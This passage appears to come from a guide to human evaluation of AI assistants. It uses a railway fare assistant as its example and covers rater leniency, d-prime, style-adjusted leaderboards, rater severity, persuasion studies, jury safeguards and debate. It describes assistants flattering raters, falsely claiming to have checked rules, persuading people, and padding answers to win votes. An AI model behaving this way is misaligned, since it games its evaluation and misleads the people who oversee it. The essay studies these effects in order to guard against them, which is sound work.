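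Matching the versions is hard. In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave students a difficult 30-question quiz, most of them with help from a polite or neutral chatbot that was wrong on nine questions. Students with the polite chatbot were slightly better at spotting its false answers and slightly less inclined to accept its answers overall, so a pleasant manner doesn't necessarily make raters lenient. But the polite answers were about 8 to 10 words longer on average. One of them, which credited Hearst Castle to an invented architect, ended by suggesting "further inquiry". The neutral version didn't, and a student could have taken the suggestion as a warning. Someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test should therefore check that both versions contain the same claims, stated with the same confidence.

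The company then randomly assigns some raters to talk with the assistant before judging its answers, and others to read a neutral record of the same answers and evidence. Raters who talk with the assistant may also learn something useful, so a third group could read transcripts of other people's conversations. This group would see much of the same information without taking part.

Finally, raters judge the answers again a week later, without access to the assistant's messages. Raters who remember their earlier decision may repeat it, so some should give their only judgement after the delay.

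| Comparison | What a difference shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly or plain version | The manner changed the ratings | Whether a live conversation would change them more |
| Conversation or neutral record | Talking with the system changed the ratings | Whether rapport, persuasion or useful information did it |
| Conversation or someone else's transcript | Taking part made a difference | Whether rapport did it, or the chance to ask one's own questions |
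| Immediate or delayed rating | The effect grew or faded | Whether raters reconsidered or just forgot |

### Telling leniency from poorer judgement

Each comparison gives two numbers for each group of raters: *H*, the share of right answers they approve, and *F*, the false approval rate. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, turns these into a measure of discrimination, *d*′ ("d-prime"), and a measure of the criterion, *c*:

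$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.8) is 0.84. A rater who approves right and wrong answers equally often has a *d*′ of 0, and a higher *d*′ means the rater is better at telling them apart. A negative *c* means the rater leans towards approving, and a positive *c* means they lean towards rejecting.

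Suppose that in the plain version, raters approve 80 of 100 right answers and 30 of 100 wrong ones. Then *d*′ is 0.84 − (−0.52), or 1.37 using unrounded values, and *c* is −½ × (0.84 − 0.52), or −0.16. The table compares this with two possible results after a friendly exchange.

| | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Correct decisions out of 200 | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
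| Plain version | 80 | 30 | 150 | 1.37 | −0.16 |
| Friendly exchange, result A | 90 | 50 | 140 | 1.28 | −0.64 |
| Friendly exchange, result B | 80 | 45 | 135 | 0.97 | −0.36 |

In result A, raters mainly became more lenient. They approved more right answers and more wrong ones, and were almost as good as before at telling the two apart. In result B, they approved 15 more wrong answers but no more right ones, so they became worse at telling right from wrong and somewhat more lenient. The number of correct decisions fell in both cases and wouldn't have shown the difference.

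With only 100 answers of each kind, these figures are imprecise. If we treat every decision as independent, the fall in *d*′ from 1.37 to 0.97 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.53, so it could be chance. The change in *c* in result A, from −0.16 to −0.64, is well above its margin of error of about 0.28.

Perfect scores cause another problem, because *z*(1) is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of approvals and 0.5 to the number of rejections before calculating the shares. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports on a model that recognised every AI-generated portrait. Its *d*′ was 3.41 with this correction and 5.50 without it, so a *d*′ based on a perfect score depends as much on the correction as on the rater.

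### Choosing a remedy

When raters have mainly become lenient, they need a stricter standard for approval. To estimate its effect, we can hold *d*′ fixed and move the criterion until raters approve 30 wrong answers again. In result A, they would still approve about 78 right answers, almost as many as before the friendly exchange. In result B, they would approve only about 67, so stopping the extra false approvals would mean rejecting 13 more right answers.

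Penalizing raters for mistaken approvals may make them stricter. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people offered AI advice, most of it wrong, almost stopped withholding answers and felt more confident. Putting money at stake partly restored their willingness to withhold answers. The evaluator could also require raters to name the fare rule that supports each approval.

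When raters' discrimination falls, they need more time, better evidence or training in what to look for. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), analysts who learned about the typical flaws of AI-generated images improved their *d*′ by 0.36, with no significant change in criterion. Similar training for the railway's raters would cover the mistakes the assistant tends to make.

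General warnings that AI makes mistakes had weak and mixed effects in the research reviewed in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026). One intervention made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of particular false claims. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising, though the evidence was limited.

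Raters can also be too strict. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets in which people received advice from an AI system. When the advice contradicted their judgement, people adopted it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a *d*′ of about 0.43 and a *c* of about +0.63. Telling these people to be more suspicious would have made their decisions worse, because the AI was right more often than they were.

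### Adjusting votes for length and formatting

Many organisations already have thousands of votes and can't rerun them with matched versions. Leaderboards instead use a statistical model to estimate what the votes would have been if the answers had looked alike. They use the same formula as a reward model, known as the Bradley–Terry model, with a strength β for each system in place of a score for each answer, and add terms for style:

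$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f x_f)}}$$

Here *x*<sub>f</sub> is the difference between the two answers on feature *f*, such as length or the number of headings, measured in standard deviations. The model estimates each γ<sub>f</sub>, the feature's association with winning, from the same votes it uses to estimate the strengths.

Suppose system A wins 60% of its votes against system B, a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. A's answers are one standard deviation longer, and γ for length is 0.39, as Huang and colleagues estimated from their second round of voting. The adjustment subtracts 0.39 for length, leaving 0.02, so the model predicts an almost even contest between answers of equal length. The adjustment is the same whether A won because of padding or because it included refund conditions that B left out, so it can remove a real advantage as well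 as a bias.

We can't distinguish these cases from the votes alone. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government. Adjusting for formatting, length and several features of the language moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking. gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3 rose 43.

The researchers then checked whether adjusted rankings agreed better than the raw ranking with tests of ability that don't depend on votes. On the broadest measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rank correlation was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after adjustment for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. The differences were small enough to be chance, and these tests measure different things from an ordinary conversation, but there was no sign that adjustment brought the ranking closer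 to ability. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both raw and adjusted rankings.

Formatting can be part of an answer's quality. Code blocks had almost no association with winning overall, but on programming questions, a one-standard-deviation increase in code blocks was associated with 13% higher odds of winning. Someone who asks for a program has a practical reason to prefer one they can copy easily.

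Adjustment also corrects only for measured features. A model that controls for length and headings doesn't account for an assistant flattering the rater or claiming to have checked a rule that it never looked up. Measured features can also pick up the effects of features left out of the model. Bold text was associated with 20% higher odds of winning when the French model included only formatting, but only 11% higher when it also included length and language.

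A system's developer can use the same votes to change its behaviour, which makes the adjustment harder to interpret. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, each AI agent received the votes on its first model and then trained that model further. One model's median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. Even after adjustment for length and formatting, its rating rose from 207 points below a reference model to 35 below. A 61-token answer is often too short to be useful, so much of this gain may reflect better answers. The model may also have learned something else that voters liked and the adjustment didn't cover. A matched-version test could help separate these explanations.

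### Adjusting for strict and lenient raters

Raters differ in how strict they are, and a system can look good because it was assigned lenient ones. Pooling raters' decisions can also understate their ability. If two raters each have a *d*′ of 1.37, but one has a criterion of −1 and the other +1, their combined approvals give a *d*′ of only about 0.85. The evaluator should therefore calculate *d*′ separately for each rater with enough answers, and then average the results.

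For scores on a scale, educational testers use a model that estimates each rater's severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied one version to AI-written summaries:

$$\ln\left(\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}}\right) = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_{jk}$$

The left side is the log odds that a summary gets score *k* rather than the score just below it. These odds rise with the summary's quality, θ<sub>n</sub>. They fall with the difficulty of the criterion, δ<sub>i</sub> (coherence might be easier to achieve than complete coverage), and with the rater's severity, ρ<sub>j</sub>. The last term, τ<sub>jk</sub>, describes how readily the rater uses each score, which accounts for raters who avoid both ends of the scale. If two raters differ in severity by 1 and are otherwise alike, the stricter one's odds of giving the higher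 score are about 37% of the other's.

The model can estimate severity only if raters overlap. If Priya scores only the old assistant and Tom only the new one, low scores for the old assistant could mean it is worse or Priya is stricter. Having both score some of the same answers helps separate these explanations.

In the summary data, 15 raters scored the output of 19 sources, including people and several AI models. After the adjustment, two AI models trained with human feedback ranked above the human-written summaries, though not on raw averages. Severe raters had scored one of these models. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the result a proof of concept. They also fitted the statistical model separately for each source, so the adjusted scores may not all be on exactly the same scale.

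Adjusting for rater severity corrects for differences between raters, but it doesn't remove capture. If a friendly assistant makes every rater more lenient, the higher scores will look like better work in a standard severity model. To detect the change, the evaluator has to estimate each rater's severity separately for friendly and plain versions of the same answers. Lower severity on the friendly versions is evidence of capture, particularly if it appears on wrong answers.

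### When decisions change but opinions of the AI don't

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) show in *Annie, Are You Okay?* why it isn't enough simply to ask raters what they thought of the assistant and whether it had influenced them. They asked 240 people with some investing experience to rank the shares of three anonymised drug companies, a task with no correct answer, then discuss the shares with an AI system and rank them again. The system argued for a ranking that the researchers had assigned in advance, whatever the person thought.

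For half the participants, the system tied its arguments to their circumstances, such as their job, income, household and values. It used the same company data and order of argument for everyone. Independently of this, half the participants got a system that matched its style to their personality.

Of those who heard arguments tied to their own lives, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. To see whether they moved towards the system's view, the researchers added up how many places each company was from its position in the system's ranking, before and after the conversation:

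$$\text{movement} = D(\text{before}, \text{AI}) - D(\text{after}, \text{AI})$$

If the system favours the ranking A, B, C and someone starts with C, B, A, the distance is 4. If they finish with A, C, B, the distance falls to 2, so they have moved 2 places towards the system's ranking. People moved an average of 1.48 places with personalised arguments and 0.98 without. Matching the style had no significant effect on rankings after correction for multiple tests, so an evaluator who varies only an assistant's tone could miss influence that comes from how it frames an argument.

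Personalised arguments made no detectable difference to seven ratings of the AI system, including its intelligence, its trustworthiness and the quality of its replies. On a seven-point scale of how right its advice was, people gave it 5.42 with personalised arguments and 5.38 without. The study could have missed small differences, and its result for likeability was inconclusive. But an evaluator relying on these ratings would have had little reason to suspect that the arguments had changed anyone's mind.

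People did notice the influence. Their average agreement that the system had influenced them was 5.20 out of 7, compared with 4.46 in the comparison group. This question detected influence that the other questions missed, but noticing the influence didn't stop people from changing their rankings. The 5.20 would have been hard to interpret without the comparison group, which already scored above the middle of the scale.

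People who disagreed most with the system at the start moved furthest towards it, even though they rated its advice as less right. This is partly because they had more room to move, but it also means that a rater who expresses doubts about the system may still be changing their decisions towards its advice.

The study is limited evidence of capture because the researchers told the system to persuade and nobody invested real money. Personalised arguments also changed the rankings without significantly changing how likely people said they were to invest in each company. The railway company can still use the study's design. Its raters can judge an answer, talk with the assistant and judge the answer again, while a control group talks about something unrelated. With gold labels, the company can also see whether raters moved towards the correct judgement or away from it.

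### How many ratings the test needs

Suppose raters approve 30% of wrong answers in the plain version, and the company wants to detect a rise to 40% in the friendly version. For an 80% chance of finding a rise of this size at the usual 5% significance level, the number of wrong answers that each group has to judge is roughly:

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = 7.85 \times \frac{0.21 + 0.24}{0.01} \approx 354$$

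The constant 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. With only 100 wrong answers in each group, as in the earlier example, the chance of detecting the rise would be about one in three.

The figure of 354 is correct only if all judgements are independent, but one rater's judgements are usually related, since a lenient rater will approve many wrong answers. If each rater judges *m* wrong answers and the correlation between one rater's judgements is *r*, the company has to multiply 354 by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 20 wrong answers per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so each group needs about 690 judgements, or 35 raters. If the company also wants to estimate discrimination, each rater needs to judge a similar number of right answers. A pilot should measure the correlation, because at 0.2 the company would need 85 raters in each group.

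Each rater should get a different set of 20 wrong answers. The company could draw each set from a pool of 100, using the same pool for both groups. If everyone got the same 20, the company would learn only how raters respond to those particular mistakes, which might be unusually easy or hard to spot.

Smaller effects take far more data to detect. Detecting a rise from 30% to 35% would take about 1,374 independent judgements in each group, nearly four times as many. The company should therefore decide before starting how large a rise it could tolerate.

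That decision also matters when the test finds no significant difference. With 35 raters in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points either way. If the friendly version raised false approvals by 3 points in the test, the true effect could plausibly range from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 10. A company that could tolerate a rise of at most 5 points still would not know whether the assistant's manner was acceptable.

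## Choosing raters and controlling what reaches them

If the railway company finds that its assistant wins approval for wrong answers, it can choose its raters differently, stop them from talking with the assistant, edit what they see, or warn them. Courts take similar steps with jurors, in roughly that order. Judges used some of these safeguards long before psychologists tested them, and the later evidence supports some more strongly than others.

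### Selecting raters

Before an American trial, the judge or the lawyers question prospective jurors, in a process called voir dire, to find out whether their beliefs or experiences would prevent them from judging the case fairly. The judge dismisses anyone who can't be fair, and each side may reject some others without giving a reason, though not because of their race, ethnicity or sex. Judges must also recuse themselves, or withdraw, from a case in which they have a stake, and in US federal courts from any case where people could reasonably question their impartiality.

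General questions seem to uncover very little bias. *The Impact of Minimal Versus Extended Voir Dire and Judicial Rehabilitation* (Salerno, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) compared brief, generic questions with detailed ones about attitudes and experiences relevant to the case. The study used 2,041 mock jurors and material from three real civil cases, according to JD Supra's *Treat Truncated Voir Dire as Useless*. The detailed questions identified 42% of jurors as people a court might exclude, according to The Fred Files, a podcast that interviewed three of the researchers. The generic questions identified fewer than 2%. Some of the 42% might have judged fairly, but a court that asked only generic questions would have had almost no chance to check.

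Asking people whether they can be fair is no better. The Civil Jury Project's *The Inability of Jurors to Self-Diagnose Bias* describes an experiment in which half the mock jurors read an article that portrayed the defendant very negatively, and the others read something irrelevant. The researchers then asked everyone standard questions about impartiality and removed those who admitted bias. The paper concludes that jurors can't diagnose their own bias. The Jury Expert's *The ubiquitous practice of prehabilitation leads prospective jurors to conceal their biases* (2014) adds that judges and lawyers can make the problem worse by telling people they must set their opinions aside, because people then hide them.

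Professionals often guess wrong about how someone will decide, even with that person's detailed questionnaire answers. In *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026) gave three jury consultants, whom lawyers hire for advice on jury selection, questionnaires completed by 137 mock jurors in an unfair-dismissal case. The consultants' majority vote correctly predicted 69.3% of the verdicts. The published figures imply that about 57% of these jurors favoured the same side, so the consultants did better than they would have by always guessing that side.

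A simple statistical model predicted 81.8% of the verdicts from jurors' attitudes, and adding their race and gender did not improve its predictions. Murthy and colleagues call this a comparison on identical information, but the model was first trained on the verdicts of 273 other people in the same case, and a lawyer preparing for a trial has no comparable data. An evaluator who reuses the same tasks could build up such a record and learn which answers to a screening questionnaire are associated with approving wrong outputs.

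The railway company should therefore ask raters specific questions. Which AI systems have they used in the past month? Do they pay for any? Do they or their close relatives work for a developer or own shares in one? Which system do they expect to do best, and would they be upset to lose access to any of them? Asking about several systems keeps raters from working out which one the company is testing. The company should ask these questions before it mentions the importance of neutrality.

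Dismissing everyone who uses a popular assistant might leave only raters with little experience of AI. *Fair Juries* (Diamond and Hans, 2023) argues that a fair jury has to be both impartial and drawn from a cross-section of the community. Unlike a court, an evaluation with several systems can give a devoted user of one system another system's answers to judge, and exclude only people with a financial or professional stake in the result.

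Screening raters can remove the attachment they bring with them, but it can't stop the assistant from winning over a neutral rater during the session. If a fifth of the raters are attached to the assistant and approve 45% of its wrong answers, while the others approve 30%, the overall false approval rate is 33%. Perfect screening would lower it by only 3 percentage points.

### Limiting contact

Courts try to stop anyone from influencing jurors in private. During a trial for tax evasion in the early 1950s, someone told a juror that he could profit from a verdict in favour of the defendant, Remmer. The juror told the judge, the FBI investigated, and the judge and prosecutors apparently concluded that the remark had been a joke. Nobody told the defence, and Remmer and his lawyers learned of the incident from the newspapers after the jury had convicted him.

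In *Remmer v. United States* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court held that courts must presume that private contact with a juror about the case is harmful, unless the government shows otherwise at a hearing that the defendant can attend. The Court sent the case back for such a hearing without finding that the contact had affected the verdict. It was also troubled that an FBI agent had visited the juror during the trial to investigate the contact, because such a visit was bound to make an impression on the juror.

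Contact with jurors can matter even when nobody means to influence them. In *Gold v. United States* (1957), the FBI had questioned people about a different case, and some of them happened to be jurors in Gold's trial. The Court held that the lack of intent did not remove the intrusion's effect. Likewise, an evaluator can act on a system's influence without first deciding whether the system intended it.

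The closest parallel to a long chat with an AI assistant is *Turner v. Louisiana* (1965), in which the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction and death sentence. The two main prosecution witnesses were deputy sheriffs. They testified that Turner had led them to the clip from the murder weapon, and one of them had obtained his written confession. The same two men helped look after the jury during the three-day trial. The deputies in charge of the jurors drove them to restaurants, ate and talked with them, and ran errands for them.

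Both men told the trial judge that they hadn't discussed the case with the jurors. The Court thought it would be "blinking reality" to ignore the prejudice in such close contact, whatever they had talked about. The verdict depended on whether jurors believed the deputies, and jurors were likely to trust the people looking after them. Turner's lawyer had cross-examined both deputies, but the Court feared that their time with the jurors had made the cross-examination almost meaningless. Justice Clark also disliked the practice, but dissented because nobody had shown that it did any harm.

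Clark was right that the case contains no measurement of harm. These rulings determine who bears the risk when nobody knows what effect a contact had, but they don't show how often contact changes a verdict. The experiments in which chatbots changed people's opinions and decisions within a single conversation are better evidence that an evaluator should limit a system's contact with raters.

The rule in *Remmer* is still a sensible default for evaluators. If a rater has contact with the assistant or its developer outside the set task, even a friendly email from the developer's staff, the evaluator should set aside that rater's scores unless someone can show that the contact was harmless. The evaluator should also tell everyone with an interest in the result about the contact, and check message logs before questioning raters, because questioning them partway through the work may change how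 they score.

Courts sometimes go further and sequester a jury, keeping jurors together and away from outside communication until the trial ends. This takes people away from their homes and work and makes them dependent on whoever is in charge. Turner's jurors spent three days with the deputies because they were sequestered. The judge had told them to get anything they needed through a deputy and to have the deputies make their telephone calls.

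Putting raters in a room without internet access may also cut them off from the fare rules they need to check. If the developer's staff run the room and answer questions, they are in the same position as the deputies. Keeping the developer away and giving raters a fixed set of reference documents is usually enough.

For most evaluations, the best way to limit contact is to have raters judge records of conversations instead of talking with the assistant. The railway company could give them the passenger's question, the assistant's answer and the rules the assistant consulted. The company should pick the conversations at random, because a developer who picks them can leave out the failures.

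Raters who see only a record can't ask the assistant what it meant, which may matter for a complicated answer. Some American courts let jurors write down a question for a witness, and the judge decides whether to ask it. Similarly, the company could have a staff member put raters' questions to the assistant and pass on the factual part of its replies.

### Removing what sways raters without informing them

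In a written record, the assistant can still flatter the rater or praise its own work. In court, Federal Rule of Evidence 403 allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof, so the evidence stays in when the two are close.

Stetson University's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain* (2025) reprints part of a legal brief about a recorded police interview. In the interview, the detective told the suspect, "We're quite confident we have the right person here." Jurors might need to hear a detective's questions to understand the suspect's replies, but this remark showed only what the police believed. The brief asked courts to cut such remarks from recordings instead of telling jurors not to treat them as true.

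An assistant's claim that it has checked everything is similar. It may impress a rater, but it is worth little as evidence unless the rater can see what the assistant checked. The company could edit its assistant's answers like this:

| What the assistant wrote | What the rater sees | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "You clearly know your rights as a passenger." | Nothing | The compliment has no bearing on the refund. |
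| "I have checked every fare rule." | A list of the rules it opened | The rater can compare the list with the answer. |
| "Passengers find this answer very helpful." | Nothing | Popularity doesn't make the answer correct. |
| "I'm not sure this covers season tickets." | The same words | The doubt tells the rater where to look. |

If the assistant opened only two rules but claimed to have checked them all, the edit would hide a false statement from the rater. The company should record such claims and score the assistant's honesty separately.

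A remark can't sway a rater who never sees it, so removing remarks before rating needs less experimental support than the other safeguards. But it is hard to remove a remark without changing anything else. Deleting whole sentences is fairly safe, though it can leave an answer abrupt or remove a useful caveat along with a compliment. When persuasive language runs through the whole answer, deleting sentences doesn't help, and someone has to restate the answer in neutral words.

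Restating an answer can make it worse or better. If "you can usually claim within 28 days" becomes "you can claim within 28 days", the answer no longer allows for exceptions and is now wrong. But an editor restating a muddled explanation has to decide what it means, and a knowledgeable editor will tend to choose the correct reading. The rater then credits the assistant with the editor's understanding.

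These changes can distort the measurement of capture. Suppose raters approve 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The company restates 100 of each, and the editor accidentally corrects ten of the wrong answers and spoils ten of the right ones. If the company keeps its old gold labels, it will count approvals like this:

$$\text{``right'' answers: } 90 \times 0.8 + 10 \times 0.3 = 75, \qquad \text{``wrong'' answers: } 90 \times 0.3 + 10 \times 0.8 = 35$$

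The raters' discrimination would appear to fall from a *d*′ of 1.37 to 1.06, even though they were as good at their job as before. The company might conclude that neutral wording confuses people.

To avoid this, someone who hasn't seen the old labels should label the restated answers. The original and restated answers must also make the same claims with the same confidence, like the friendly and plain versions in the company's test. An AI model can do the restating, but it shouldn't be the system under test, and its versions need the same checks. If the evaluation compares several systems, the same editor should restate all of their answers, because otherwise the ratings may reflect differences between the editors.

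### Telling raters to ignore it

Warning raters takes less work than editing what they see, and courts depend on warnings. When jurors hear something they shouldn't have, the judge usually tells them to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 175 statistical tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that the evidence still had a small but consistent effect despite these instructions.

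Less of the influence remained when the judge explained that the evidence was unreliable, hearsay or irrelevant than when the judge gave no reason or said that the evidence had been obtained illegally. This makes sense if jurors mainly want to reach the correct verdict. They would then have a reason to use an illegally recorded confession, which may still be true, but not evidence that is probably false. A reminder at the end of the trial to disregard all inadmissible evidence was also associated with a smaller effect, and jury deliberation may have helped too.

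Scholars disagree about how to read these results. In *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other*, the legal scholar David Sklansky (2013) reviewed 33 published experiments and found that such instructions sometimes worked, sometimes failed and sometimes backfired. The brief that Stetson University reprints quotes him as writing that they "do not work", but he was describing the conventional view, which he rejects. In one of the experiments, sensational evidence biased mock jurors only if someone objected to it or the judge ruled it inadmissible. This is a reason for evaluators not to mark their deletions.

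Sklansky points out that some researchers concluded that telling jurors to ignore evidence had failed, when they had compared those jurors only with jurors who never heard the evidence. Suppose 40% of mock jurors convict without the forbidden evidence, 60% convict after hearing it, and 48% convict if the judge then tells them to ignore it. The instruction would have removed 12 of the 20 percentage points that the evidence added, but comparing only the 48% with the 40% would miss this. An evaluator who tests a warning needs all three groups for the same reason.

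*Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) did include all three groups, and added a fourth. In its second experiment, 624 people read about a fatal shooting in a bar, and three of the four groups learned that the defendant had an old conviction. One of these three read no objection to the conviction, another read an instruction to disregard it, and the last got the instruction with four additions. The defence lawyer questioned why the prosecution had mentioned the conviction, and the judge explained why old convictions are less relevant. The jurors also promised to ignore inadmissible evidence and advised future jurors on how to do so.

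The instruction alone made no detectable difference. The full package led to fewer convictions than the instruction alone, but only on a one-sided test (*p* = 0.049), and the overall comparison of the four groups was not significant (*p* = 0.37). Sandberg and colleagues think the package shows early promise and take the results as further evidence that ordinary instructions don't work. Neither conclusion is secure, because mentioning the conviction had no detectable effect on verdicts, so the instruction had little to remove. People who got the package convicted even less often than people who never heard about the conviction. If that wasn't chance, the package made them more reluctant to convict in general.

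A stronger warning can clearly have that effect. Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, showed 335 people a video of a murder trial that depended on one eyewitness. In some versions the police had followed good procedure when the witness identified the suspect, and in others they had asked leading questions and made other mistakes. The judge gave either a short standard instruction or New Jersey's detailed one, which explains how memory fails and which police procedures to distrust. If we count a conviction on strong testimony as a correct approval and one on weak testimony as a false approval, we can calculate discrimination and criterion as before:

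| Instruction | Convicted on strong testimony | Convicted on weak testimony | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26% | 23% | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Detailed | 12% | 9% | 0.17 | 1.26 |

The detailed instruction cut convictions by more than half, both when the testimony was weak and when it was strong. It made jurors less willing to convict but barely changed how well they told weak testimony from strong, even though it covered the mistakes that distinguished the two.

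Teaching raters how to assess evidence may work better than warning them. Papailiou and colleagues cite an experiment in which 293 students read a short description of a murder trial. With standard instructions, about 30% convicted whether the testimony was strong or weak. After a 24-slide presentation on what makes an identification reliable, 55% convicted on strong testimony and 16% on weak (*d*′ of about 1.12). The two experiments aren't directly comparable because these students didn't watch a trial. But the slides gave them a way to examine the evidence as well as a reason to doubt it.

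Some warnings fail because people don't take them in. In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory* (2024), a judge's warning about misinformation had no effect on mock jurors' memory errors or decisions. Only 6.5% of participants mentioned the warning when asked to summarise the judge's instructions, and 25% didn't remember receiving it when asked directly.

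Warnings can't replace exclusion where exclusion is practical, because they leave some of the influence in place and a forceful one may make raters reject good work along with bad. They are still worth using for whatever the evaluator can't remove. A warning such as "Ignore the assistant's tone" gives raters no reason to comply. It would be better to tell them that the assistant claims to have checked the rules as often in its wrong answers as in its right ones, show them two examples, and repeat the point just before they score.

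### When conversation is part of the job

An evaluator can't remove contact between raters and the assistant when testing warmth or conversational skill. A passenger stranded at midnight needs correct advice from an assistant that is also patient and easy to talk to. A neutral record would leave out much of what the company wants to measure, and raters have to talk with an assistant to judge how that feels.

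The company can split the rating between two groups. People in the first group talk with the assistant about a realistic problem, then rate whether it listened, explained things clearly and treated them well, but not whether it was accurate. People in the second group never talk with the assistant. They receive neutral records of the same conversations, along with the fare rules, and judge only whether the advice was correct and complete.

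The second group needs to see what the passengers said, since good advice depends on their circumstances. The editor should remove remarks such as "thank you, you've been wonderful", which would tell raters how someone else felt about the assistant, but keep any facts the passengers revealed. If passengers tell a friendly assistant more about their journey and get better advice as a result, the second group's scores will rightly reflect that.

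The company should keep the two scores separate, because in an average, a pleasant conversation can make up for wrong advice. Suppose assistant X scores 4.6 for conversation on a scale from 1 to 5 and gives correct advice 82% of the time, while assistant Y scores 4.1 and is correct 94% of the time. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, the conversation scores are 90 for X and 77.5 for Y. X then has the higher average, 86 to 85.75. If the company had decided beforehand that no assistant could pass with less than 90% accuracy, X would have failed regardless of its conversation score.

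The split protects the accuracy score but not the conversation score, because people in the first group may still mistake flattery for good listening, and patience can't be checked against an answer key. The company can reduce this risk by asking them about particular events, such as whether the assistant noticed a misunderstanding or told the passenger something unwelcome when it needed to. It can also include conversations in which the passenger is wrong about the rules, where a flattering assistant will give in instead of disagreeing kindly.

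## Giving raters an opposing argument

Removing compliments from an assistant's answer doesn't restore information the assistant left out. Suppose the railway's assistant tells a passenger that her ticket is non-refundable and doesn't mention the exception for cancelled trains. A neutral record of that answer will omit the exception too, and a busy rater may not think to look for it. American and British courts leave the search for omissions to the opposing lawyer, who has good reason to find facts the other side would prefer the court not to hear.

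Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, quote the usual defence of the adversary system, that a court is most likely to hear all the relevant facts if a skilled advocate investigates for each side. Their experiments support only part of that defence.

### Opposing lawyers in the laboratory

In 1972, the same three researchers tested whether opposing speakers help a decision-maker overcome an initial bias. *Presentation of Evidence and Factfinding Precision* (Damaska, 1975) describes the experiment in detail. College students heard 50 short statements of fact, 25 on each side, and decided whether a man in a tavern brawl had used lawful force to defend himself. Some students heard one person read all 50 statements, while others heard a "prosecution" speaker and a "defense" speaker read 25 each. Diamond and Zeisel's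 *Book Review* (1977) of the researchers' work reports that half the students had first heard about a series of similar cases, most of them involving unlawful force.

Students with this bias found the man guilty more often when one person read everything aloud. Among the other students, the number of speakers made no significant difference to the verdicts. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people discount what partisan speakers say but are less critical of someone who seems balanced. If so, an assistant that lists the arguments against its own answer may do less to correct a rater's expectations than an opponent who makes the same points.

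Damaska objects that nobody had established whether the man had acted lawfully. The biased students who found him guilty may have been right, so the experiment measured resistance to bias, not accuracy. The students also had to take every statement as true, which made the task more like listening to closing speeches than weighing evidence.

In the 1973 experiment, 104 first-year law students played the lawyers. They used points they believed would affect their pay to buy facts about a similar case, then chose which facts to pass on to the court. The researchers told some students to win for their client and others to help the judge reach a fair decision. They also controlled the share of available facts that favoured the client. The table shows the share of facts reaching the court that favoured one party, here called Adams.

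| Who presented the facts | 25% of facts favoured Adams | 50% favoured Adams | 75% favoured Adams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neutral lawyers | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Adams's lawyer and a neutral one | 33% | 60% | 88% |
| A partisan lawyer for each side | 36% | 50% | 64% |

When the evidence was balanced, two partisan lawyers cancelled each other out. When it was lopsided, they made the weaker case look stronger than it was, because the lawyer with the weaker case searched harder, buying 27.5 facts on average to the opponent's 17. If each had presented only the helpful facts, the court would have heard about 6.9 for the weaker side and 12.8 for the stronger. The weaker side would then have had 35% of the total, very close to the 36% that Lind and colleagues observed.

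The partisan lawyers did not present more facts in total than the neutral ones. Lind and colleagues suggest the distortion could be useful, because the first facts lawyers find may be unrepresentative, and extra digging by the losing side would then correct for that. But if an assistant's answer is right and nearly all the evidence supports it, a determined opponent will make it look more doubtful than it should. Each condition had only five to ten pairs of students, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

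An ordinary evaluation is most like the middle row, since the system argues for its own answer and nobody argues against it.

### One question, argued by one side or by two

AI researchers usually compare debate with consultancy. Suppose a passenger with an advance ticket asks for her money back because the railway cancelled her train. A rater who hasn't read the long fare rules has to choose between "refund" and "no refund". Rule 12 makes advance tickets non-refundable, but rule 87 lets passengers claim a refund on any ticket if the railway cancels the train.

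A consultancy would go like this:

1. The experimenter tosses a coin to decide which answer the AI system must defend. It lands on "no refund".
2. The system argues for that answer and quotes rule 12. Software confirms that the quotation matches the text.
3. The rater asks whether there are exceptions. The system describes one for passengers who fall ill, which is true but doesn't help this passenger.
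4. After a few rounds, the rater decides.

In a debate, a second system defends "refund":

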